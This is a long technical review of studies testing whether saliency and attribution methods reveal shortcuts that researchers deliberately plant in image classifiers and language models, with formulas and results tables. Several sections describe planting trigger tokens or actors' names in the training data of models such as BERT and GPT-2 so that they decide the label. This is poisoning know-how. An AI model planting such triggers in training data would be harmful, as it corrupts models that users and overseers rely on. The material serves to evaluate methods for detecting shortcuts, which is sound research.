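Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before developers examine a real model. Developers should train other models that are guaranteed to use certain known features, and check that the planned attribution method highlights those features. A hospital worried that its model relies on timestamps could copy its X-rays, shuffle the diagnoses, add a timestamp to the images now labeled positive, and train a network on them. If the method doesn't highlight the timestamp on that network, its failure to highlight timestamps on the real model isn't evidence that the real model ignores them.

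Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a second network to the trial run, trained on images in which the timestamp appears equally often in both classes. Its maps should highlight the corner much less, or not at all. Without this comparison, a method that highlights every sharp white mark would pass.

A successful rehearsal is evidence about only one kind of signal. SHAP tracked watermarks reasonably well but did not show the same pattern with the other four manipulations, so a hospital that rehearsed only with timestamps could not assume that SHAP would also reveal a brightness difference between two scanners. The developers also have to think of a signal before they can rehearse with it. Serena Booth, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the real correlation might be something people cannot perceive at all, such as the image's resolution.

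## Planted signals that the user does not know about

Developers who already suspect a signal hardly need an attribution method, since they can test the model with and without the signal. Saliency maps would be more useful if they revealed signals that nobody suspects, which is the use people most often claim for them. *ExSum* (2022) lists this among the real-world uses of explanations and gives the example of a hospital's watermark on COVID-19 X-rays.

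A planted signal is harder to discover than to confirm. A user who already suspects a particular signal can choose images that contain it, compute the map for the class it predicts and look in the right place. Without that suspicion, the user has to come across such an image by chance and then realise that the bright patch on the map is a fault. If 1 percent of the images contain the signal, a user who looks at 20 random maps has an 82 percent chance of seeing none with the signal. The user could then notice the problem only if maps of ordinary images also looked odd.

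Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (ICLR 2022).

### Tags, stripes and blur

The experiment used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling apart ten breeds of dog. In each task, Adebayo and colleagues planted a signal in the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-ray task, the signal was in the images of children who had not reached puberty.

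They then measured whether the trained network relied on the signal. If $c(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for an image $x$ without the signal, $\tilde{x}$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that the signal marks, the spurious score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_j = P\big(c(\tilde{x}) = j \,\big|\, c(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is the share of images that switch to class $j$ when the signal appears. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A high score proves that the tag can override the hand in the network's prediction, but the network may still use the hand.

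The three main measures use structural similarity, $S$, the same comparison of pictures as in the 2020 study of birds and dogs. Let $M_s$ and $M_n$ be the saliency maps of a spurious and a normal network, and let $G$ be the correct map for the spurious network, which highlights only the signal. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known signal} &= S\big(M_s(\tilde{x}),\, G\big)\\
\text{unknown signal} &= S\big(M_s(x),\, M_n(x)\big)\\
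\text{false alarm} &= S\big(M_n(\tilde{x}),\, M_s(\tilde{x})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

A method should score high on the first measure and low on the other two. The unknown-signal measure covers the case where a user has only images without the signal. If the two networks produce similar maps for those images, the user will not be able to detect the faulty network from the maps. A variant of the false-alarm measure, $S(M_n(\tilde{x}), G)$, compares the normal network's map directly with the map that would be correct for the spurious network.

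These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, averaged over five networks of each kind:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the correct map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row looks encouraging until one compares it with the last. Both rows use tagged images and the same target, but the networks in the last row ignore the tag, and their maps still score between 0.46 and 0.61. What counts is therefore the difference between the two rows, which the paper does not calculate:

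| Known signal minus false alarm | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knees | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the dog photographs, the methods barely distinguish a network that relies on the tag from one that ignores it, and the gradient ranks the two in the wrong order. So even when the signal is known and visible, a bright tag on an attribution map is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Clark and colleagues later found the same with watermarks.

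Some of the similarity may be unrelated to the tag, because two mostly black images resemble each other whatever their few bright pixels show. The correct map is black outside the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues describe the maps of hand X-rays as faint. Measuring the share of attribution inside the tag, as Zhou and colleagues did, would have distinguished a false alarm from a dark map.

Guided Backprop has the best known-signal score on all three datasets, so a test that used only that measure would rank it first. But its maps also differ the least between normal and spurious networks. This is expected, because its maps depend so little on what a network has learned.

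### The blurred background

When the planted signal is a blur, the known-signal scores fall to 0.13–0.21 on hands, 0.13–0.31 on knees, and 0.29–0.35 on dogs. These networks had passed the same spurious-score test as those that relied on the tag, so the blur affected their predictions, but the attribution maps did not match it.

The correct map is less clear here. A network could detect the blur from one small patch of background, or from the contrast between a sharp hand and the blurred background, so a faithful map might highlight only the patch or the hand's outline. The size of the region alone does not explain the low scores, since the same four methods matched background masks much better in the 2020 study.

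A table in the paper's appendix gives different figures, 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The failure on blur is still plausible because Zhou and colleagues also got poor results with it, but these figures need to be replicated.

### Do the maps of ordinary images give a warning?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal measure that the maps do not reveal a tag or stripe the user doesn't know about. Their figures for the tag do not support this very well. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three datasets. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. The maps of normal and spurious networks therefore differ a good deal, even on images without the tag. Only Guided Backprop, at 0.64 to 0.75, comes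 close to the high similarity that would support the conclusion.

Low similarity does not show that a user could detect the tag from the maps either. Two normal networks trained from different random seeds also produce different maps, and if those are just as dissimilar, a score of 0.39 cannot be attributed to the tag. The paper reports no comparison between normal networks, although five of each kind were trained and could have been used to check this. Its only reference points are the similarity between pairs of random-noise images and between pairs of natural photographs, both close to zero.

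*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) suggests how large the effect of the seed could be. The researchers trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and about the same accuracy, then compared their maps of the same chest X-rays. For SmoothGrad, the similarity was 0.176 on one dataset and 0.270 on the other. SmoothGrad's maps of two different patients, both made from one network, were more similar, at about 0.31. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the similarity between paired networks was below 0.5 on both datasets.

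If hand X-rays behave similarly, retraining alone could explain the whole difference between the normal and spurious networks. The comparison is rough, since the datasets and architectures differ and Arun and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, which probably lowers the similarity. Even so, the unknown-signal figures can't be interpreted without a baseline from normal networks.

Even a good baseline would leave two difficulties. First, the measure compares two networks, but a user normally has only one and must judge its map alone. Second, on some images even a faithful map may not reveal that the network relies on the tag. Suppose the spurious network is given an untagged X-ray of a teenager. It correctly rules out the tagged class because the tag is missing, then uses the bones to choose among the other four classes. A faithful map would highlight the bones, perhaps with some attribution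 on the empty corner, and would look much like a normal network's map.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They constructed ideal maps, which highlight a planted stripe exactly when they should, and random maps of pure noise. The unknown-signal measure gave 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the random ones, so it did not distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. The near-perfect score for noise is odd, because Adebayo and colleagues got less than 0.001 for random images. Structural similarity depends on the brightness range the software assumes, so a different setting may explain the gap, but the raw score means little by itself either way.

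Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the maps of the other 30. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. These are the results for Integrated Gradients on dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a collection of rendered solids:

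| Planted signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, no signal and another class | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, no signal and another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The maps thus contain information about the fault even for images that lack the signal and are not in the class it marks. Cardozo and colleagues report that people see nothing unusual in these maps for 3dshapes, although the classifier is almost never wrong.

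This does not amount to discovering an unknown signal, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose status was already known, including 70 that relied on the signal it was trained to detect. Someone searching for an unsuspected fault would have no such collection. It is also suspicious that real maps did better than ideal ones. On images without the signal from another class, the ideal maps are identical for both kinds of network, and the classifier scored 0.492 with them. Its success with real maps on such images must come from some other difference between the networks, perhaps a side effect of training on different data. That difference could be a useful clue, but it isn't an attribution to the signal.

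### Two hundred people, with and without a hint

Adebayo and colleagues also put the explanations in front of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group that the dog classifier might rely on spurious signals and gave the other no hint. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. Using the 2020 study's scale of 1 to 5, they rated how willing they were to recommend the model. The median ratings were:

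| Shown | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Spurious model, no hint | Spurious model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had the hint and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. People who had the hint and saw SmoothGrad maps rated it at the midpoint of the scale, even though they could look for the tag.

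TCAV had an advantage in this comparison, because it can produce a score for "tag" only if somebody has collected pictures of tags. In the hand X-ray experiment, TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ detectably between normal and spurious networks. A user who doesn't think to test for a tag therefore gets no warning from TCAV.

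The paper calls all the explanations ineffective without a hint, which is right if the aim is to make people reject the model. Still, without a hint, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The paper marks the lower ratings of the spurious model as statistically significant. Explanations seem to have made some people uneasy without telling them what was wrong, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how many.

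### Looking for patterns across a whole dataset

It is also hard to judge a model as a whole by inspecting maps one at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a few reassuring maps do not show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. An obvious remedy is to compute maps for thousands of images and use software to find recurring patterns.

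*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) did this three years before the ICLR paper, with a method called SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a map for every image of a class, links similar maps, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A matrix built from these links has one eigenvalue near zero for each well-separated group, followed by a jump, so the eigenvalues indicate the number of groups. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the method to brain scans and averages the maps in each group, so a person only has to inspect a few pictures.

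The first case involved an older type of image classifier and a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag in the corner. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the prediction changed to "horse". SpRAy sorted the attribution maps for the horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. The researchers already knew about the tag by then, so this result showed only that SpRAy could recover it.

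In the second case, SpRAy found a signal that the researchers did not know about. They had inspected a neural network's maps for all 20 classes by hand and found nothing wrong with the aeroplanes. SpRAy then revealed a group of aeroplane maps that highlighted the edges of the picture. The researchers had padded the borders of the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on the borders. This is better evidence that attribution can find an unknown signal than anything in the planted-signal experiments, because nobody had put the signal there on purpose. But it is a single success, so it does not show how many faults the method misses.

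Clustering suits signals that stay in one place and occur in only some of the images. The source tag formed two groups, apparently because its position differs between portrait and landscape images. A tag that could appear anywhere might therefore form no group. A person also has to decide what each group means. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that an unusual group may reflect a shortcut or a valid but rare way of recognising the class.

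Software can also propose the concepts for TCAV by cutting the images into segments and grouping similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of one such method, ACE, on their images. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

### OSCAR

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace the visual inspection with a statistical test. Their method, OSCAR, published in December 2025, needs a recorded attribute of each image that might be the source of a shortcut, such as the patient's sex. It then compares three networks:

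- the test network, which is the one under examination
- a baseline network, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly unrelated
- an attribute network, trained on the baseline's images to predict the attribute itself

For each network, OSCAR divides every test image's map into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all the images. If the test network uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute network's. Some resemblance is inevitable, since any network will rank a face above the empty corners, and the baseline serves to remove it. With $r$ for the correlation between two rankings and $T$, $A$ and $B$ for the test, attribute and baseline networks, the main measure is the partial correlation:

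$$r_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

If the test and attribute rankings have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.7 with the baseline, their partial correlation is only 0.22, because most of their agreement is expected from their shared correlation with the baseline. If each instead has a correlation of 0.3 with the baseline, the partial correlation is 0.56. OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to the result, which shows where the shortcut may be.

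Achara and colleagues tested it on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 on faces, 0.76 to 0.92 on chest X-rays and 0.89 on brain scans. The results were stable on the faces, where they repeated the training with different seeds. Ranking whole regions and taking medians over many images evidently removes much of the variation that makes single maps hard to compare.

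These high values are less impressive than they seem, because the label matched the attribute in 99.5 percent of the test network's training images for both faces and chest X-rays. A network that learns "blond" from such data has practically been taught to recognise women, so its maps should resemble those of a gender classifier. A more demanding experiment raised the share of images where the label and attribute did not match from 0.5 to 40 percent in steps. As the shortcut became less reliable, accuracy on the group with the worst results rose, and the partial correlation fell to about zero on chest X-rays and below zero on faces.

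Over the same steps, a simple classifier's ability to read gender from the face network's internal features barely changed (its AUROC was 0.982 at the start and 0.972 with balanced data). A network can encode an attribute without using it as a shortcut, and OSCAR responded to the network's use of gender rather than the encoding.

The researchers also used the region maps to change the networks' behaviour. They turned down the features from regions linked to the shortcut, turned up those linked to the task, and measured accuracy on the worst-served group. As a control, they moved the same weights to the wrong places:

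| Network and data | Unchanged | OSCAR's regions | Misplaced regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.79 | 74.80 | 21.14 |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.19 | 37.99 | 27.07 |
| ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 25.87 | 30.25 | 21.20 |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.62 | 33.36 | 26.10 |

The large gain for ResNet-50 on faces is good evidence that OSCAR had found regions that influenced the network's predictions, since misplacing the weights removed the gain. On chest X-rays, the gain was small or absent. Achara and colleagues suggest that this is because the fluid appears in different places in different patients, so a fixed map of regions cannot separate it from the shortcut.

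OSCAR's significance test probably overstates the significance of its correlations. The test estimates how often shuffling the regions at random would produce such a high correlation, which treats every region as independent. However, the attributions come from Grad-CAM, which for a ResNet-50 and images of this size produces a 7 by 7 grid, enlarged smoothly to fill the picture. OSCAR divides that picture into at least 64 regions, more than the 49 values in the grid, so neighbouring regions have similar ranks and high correlations arise by chance more often than the shuffling implies. OSCAR also requires the images to be roughly aligned, as cropped faces and chest X-rays are, but most photographs are not.

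Even so, OSCAR covers a useful case between a known signal and a completely unknown one. The user has to name an attribute but doesn't need to know what the signal looks like or where it is. A hospital could enter the site where each X-ray was taken and might find that the important region was a corner with a tag that nobody had noticed. The user has nothing to enter if nobody recorded the site, or if the shortcut comes from a scanner setting that isn't in any database.

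## Planted shortcut words in text models

If experimenters insert one word that decides the label, the correct saliency map highlights only that word, whereas the correct map for a planted blur is uncertain.

The text equivalent of a hospital tag is a phrase such as "3 out of 10" in a film review. Ross and colleagues showed in 2021 that BERT, a pretrained transformer, can learn to rely on such ratings and largely ignore the rest of the review. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built a test around shortcuts of this kind. Zhou and colleagues had randomised every label in their reviews, but this test keeps the ordinary task alongside the shortcut:

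1. Sample real texts, insert shortcut tokens (words or word pieces) at random positions, and set each label as the shortcut dictates.
2. Add these texts to the original data, which makes it 20 percent larger, and train a model on the mixture.
3. Test the model on new texts that all contain the shortcut. It should get almost all of them right, while a model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance.
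4. Rank each text's tokens with the attribution method and check whether the shortcut tokens come first.

The shortcuts use two tokens, "#0" and "#1", that never occur in the original data. There are three types:

- **Single token:** "#0" gives the text label 0, and "#1" gives it label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if a particular third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

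For the last two types, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone does not predict the label.

The researchers planted each type of shortcut in film reviews from SST2 (about 20 tokens each) and IMDB (about ten times longer), and in a set of Wikipedia comments, 9 percent of them toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM on each resulting dataset. All 18 models correctly classified at least 99.7 percent of the texts containing shortcuts, while models trained on the original data got 50 percent right.

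This check is strong for single tokens but incomplete for tokens in context, because neither test set includes texts with a lone token. A model that used "#0" and ignored the third token would pass. The training data make this less likely, but if it happened, a method that correctly highlighted only "#0" would lose half its score.

### Scoring one sentence

If the shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision is the fraction of them among the $k$ tokens with the highest scores, averaged over all texts:

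$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of shortcut tokens in the top } k}{k}$$

The sentence "The #1 plot drags but #0 the cast is superb" contains the ordered pair "#1" and "#0", and its label is 1 because "#1" comes first. If a method scores "#1" at 0.9, "superb" at 0.6, "drags" at 0.4, "#0" at 0.3 and every other word lower, its top two tokens are "#1" and "superb". Only "#1" belongs to the pair, so precision is 0.5. A random ranking of the ten tokens would average 0.2.

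A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list a user must read to find every shortcut token. Here it is 4, and a perfect method would score 2. This measure distinguishes a method that ranks the second token slightly too low from one that ranks it far down the list.

### Which methods found the words

The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. Integrated Gradients has its best baseline for each model.

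| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

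The plain gradient, with the right norm, is nearly perfect on BERT and mediocre on the LSTM. Gradient times input shows the opposite pattern. A developer who tested methods on the LSTM could choose one of the worst for BERT. Success on single-token shortcuts also doesn't reliably predict success on harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut but scored only 0.35 for tokens in context on IMDB.

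Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they did not test this. Each result comes from one training run, and the attention results of Zhou and colleagues varied widely between runs. Gaps of a few hundredths may therefore be due to chance. The gradient's lead on BERT is unlikely to be, because it holds on all three datasets.

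### How small choices change the ranking

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 entries in this version of BERT. The gradient for a token also has 768 entries, which must be reduced to a single score. Two ways to do this are the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, and the mean, in which positive and negative entries can cancel. These can rank tokens in opposite orders. For example, with only two entries, a gradient of (3, −3) has an L2 norm of 4.2 and a mean of 0, while (1, 1) has an L2 norm of 1.4 and a mean of 1.

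On BERT, using the mean instead of the norm lowered single-token precision from 0.99 to 0.41. On SST2, the planted token ranked first in 41 percent of texts, but its average rank was 12th. It must therefore have averaged about 20th in the other texts, which is near the bottom for texts of this length. The token still had an extreme score, but the sign of the mean seems to have been nearly arbitrary. Ranking by absolute value would probably have recovered much of the lost precision.

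Pezeshkpour and colleagues reported a precision of 12 to 13 percent for planted words in SST2. Bastings and colleagues blame this low precision on the use of the mean, but their own precision with the mean is three times higher, so something else must have contributed.

Other settings mattered nearly as much:

- **Baseline:** for single tokens on IMDB with BERT, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token.
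- **Output:** explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered Integrated Gradients from 0.70 to 0.28 for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, again on BERT with the mask baseline.
- **Placeholder:** for tokens in context on SST2, LIME scored 0.88 when it replaced hidden words with BERT's token for unknown words and 0.62 with the mask token. Fine-tuning never uses the mask token, so this looks like distribution shift.

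Increasing Integrated Gradients from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly helped. With a baseline of zero, it had the same precision as gradient times input on all nine BERT models. A possible reason is that both methods measure the effect of shrinking an embedding towards zero, and this effect may be small because BERT rescales embeddings to a standard size before its first layer.

Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods around five hidden choices, including the baseline and the path. The five do not include how to reduce a gradient to one number, although this made more difference on BERT than the choice between some methods.

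### Why combinations are harder

Suppose a planted pair adds 1 to the model's score only when both tokens are present, and "superb" adds 0.6 by itself:

$$f = x_1 x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the token is present and 0 if absent. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients (with a baseline of 0) divide the pair's credit equally, so the planted tokens get 0.5 each and "superb" gets 0.6. Precision is 0.5, even though the pair matters more than "superb". The gradients are 1, 1 and 0.6, so both planted tokens rank above "superb".

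Scores that add up to the output must divide the pair's score of 1 between the two tokens. This is not a mistake, but it makes both tokens rank lower in a list of single words. That fits the BERT results, where the performance of LIME and Integrated Gradients dropped much more than the gradient's when the shortcut grew to two tokens. It does not explain the LSTM results, where the gradient typically found only one of the two tokens.

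With ordered pairs, precision also does not measure whether the highlights show a user that order matters. "#0 … #1" and "#1 … #0" have opposite labels, but a perfect method highlights the same two tokens in both, so the user would have to compare many texts to notice the effect of order.

Some methods score combinations of tokens directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans on BERT. It evaluates them by sufficiency, which measures how the output changes when only the top-scored text is kept, and comprehensiveness, which measures how it changes when that text is removed. Planting a pair of shortcut words would have tested the scores more directly.

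### Real words and transformers

The tokens "#0" and "#1" stand out from the surrounding text, so a method that highlighted any odd token could do well. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early generative language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and a different actor's name predicted each label.

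When 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained planted names, inserting the name that contradicted a review's label lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At 0.1 percent, the model's reliance depended on the name. Inserting Morgan Freeman's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.6 to 53.7 percent, while inserting Meryl Streep's lowered it only from 77.6 to 76.8 percent, so an attribution method that gave Streep's name a low score in that model might well have been right.

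Eshuijs and colleagues scored the methods by putting either the planted name or a random name in the same place and measuring how well the attributions separated the two. A method that highlights every name would score poorly on this test. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the names better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method traces the influence of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Switching off the heads it identified cut the accuracy loss from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that the model relied on those heads.

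In a review that ended with the rating "4/10", the method from Eshuijs and colleagues gave its highest score to "10". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has the whole rating only when it reaches "10". The score correctly locates the decision, but a reader might conclude that only the number 10 mattered. The researchers warn that the highest score could similarly fall on a full stop where the model has gathered information from the whole sentence.

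*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) varied the strength of planted shortcuts in Yelp reviews. For BERT, SHAP's scores for the planted words fell as the shortcut weakened, as they should, though the averages come from only 100 texts.

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) changed the gendered words in 1,610 sentences and trained BERT to classify the versions. In one dataset, only words for the subject change, so in "He touches the heart of his aunt" the word "aunt" is gendered but doesn't help identify the version. Attributions matched the changed words better when training also updated BERT's embeddings. Low scores may therefore partly reflect associations from BERT's earlier training, and a faithful method should show those associations.

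### A hospital token in images with text

A model that receives an X-ray and a written report can take a shortcut through either one. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, tested a method for finding out which, called counterfactual modality attribution (CMA). It searches for small edits to the image and text that change the prediction, then restores the original image, the original text or both. If $v$ is the log-odds of the original prediction with the listed parts restored, the contributions are

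$$\begin{aligned}
\Phi_{\text{image}} &= v(\text{image}) - v(\varnothing)\\
\Phi_{\text{text}} &= v(\text{text}) - v(\varnothing)\\
\Phi_{\text{both}} &= v(\text{image, text}) - v(\text{image}) - v(\text{text}) + v(\varnothing)
\end{aligned}$$

For example, suppose $v$ is −3 with neither the image nor the text restored, 3.5 with only the image, −2.5 with only the text and 4 with both. Then the image contributes 6.5, the text 0.5 and their interaction 0. CMA flags an input for review when its three contributions are unusual compared with those of a reference group.

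The classifier used Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to label 2,182 chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal. A hospital token burned into 6 percent of the images marked them as abnormal. In a second dataset, a small corner marker or a line of text revealed the handwritten digit. Hasić and colleagues kept only the shortcut cases in which the prediction followed the planted signal even though the other evidence contradicted it.

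The table shows how well each method separated these cases from inputs without a shortcut, measured by AUROC, and how well it located the hospital token. Overlap is the area shared by the highlighted and planted regions, divided by the total area they cover.

| Method | Detection, digits | Detection, X-rays | Overlap, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – |
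| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.14 |
| Gradient times input | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.08 |

InterSHAP and CMA are nearly tied on detection. CMA's advantage is that it locates the token, while InterSHAP only separates the contributions of image and text.

Hasić and colleagues report AUROC for the competing methods and flag rates for CMA. At a threshold of 0.10, CMA flagged every hospital token, every corner marker and 73.8 percent of the text shortcuts, and it flagged no inputs without a shortcut. At 0.20, it flagged 81.0 percent of the text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4 percent on digits and 6.7 percent on X-rays.

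The X-ray figures come from at most ten inputs of each kind, each explained three times. Even with no false alarms in ten inputs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

The X-ray test also made the shortcut easy for CMA to detect, because adding the token shifted the attribution from 72 percent on the text to 78 percent on the image. A misleading phrase in the report might have left the profile almost unchanged. CMA would also miss a shortcut present in most images, because it flags only what is unusual.

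### Generative language models

GPT-2 and Gemma are generative models, but in these tests they only chose between fixed labels. Few studies yet test attribution on freely generated text where it is known which inputs the model relies on. Most recent studies use some form of deletion test. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes sentences from prompts to Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Saliency-R1* (2026) deletes and restores pixels in images given to a vision-language model. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), perturbing the tokens ranked highest by two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation fixed all 60 model failures in a set, and perturbing those ranked highest by the gradient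 fixed 96.7 percent. Scores this close give little evidence about which method is better.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a planted-signal test. It puts an irrelevant story before a passage that answers a science question, then subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the passage. But the model may have learned the answer in training, for example that photosynthesis happens in leaves, and need neither text. The scores are also hard to interpret. Attributions are defined to add up to 1, so a method with no negative attributions cannot score above 1, yet HETA scores as high as 5.10.

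*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses grammar to define the correct attribution. When BERT, GPT-2 or Llama 3 chooses between a singular and a plural verb, the attribution should fall on the verb's subject. The grammatical rule is clear, but a model could pick the correct form using another word.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) plants its ground truth by fine-tuning language models on invented facts, but it tests methods that trace an answer to training documents rather than to words in the prompt. Changing how the methods computed gradients and counting only each document's top-scored tokens, instead of averaging over all of them, raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

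Studies of models' own explanations already plant hints in prompts, which provides much of what a planted-signal test of attribution methods would need. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds six kinds of hint that point to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) adds hints to multiple-choice questions and records whether each one changes the model's answer. An attribution method should rank the hint highly when it changed the answer. The correct ranking is less certain when the answer stayed the same, because the hint may still have shifted the model's probabilities.

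## Hand-built models and disputes over the right answer

Experimenters who plant a signal and then train a model have to infer from its behaviour which features it relies on, and they can get this wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter, but the network they trained reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of that network would have scored worse for leaving out the centre. Their benchmark, AttributionLab, avoids the problem because they set the network's weights by hand.

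### A network that counts colours

AttributionLab's main network looks at coloured patches on a dark background and names the most common colour. Its basic part is a detector for one whole number $N$, built from ReLU units:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. With $N = 127$, an input of 127 is greater than 126 but not greater than 127, so the detector outputs 1 − 0 = 1. An input of 128 is greater than both, and the output is 0. A pixel's colour consists of three such numbers, for red, green and blue, and another unit checks that all three match:

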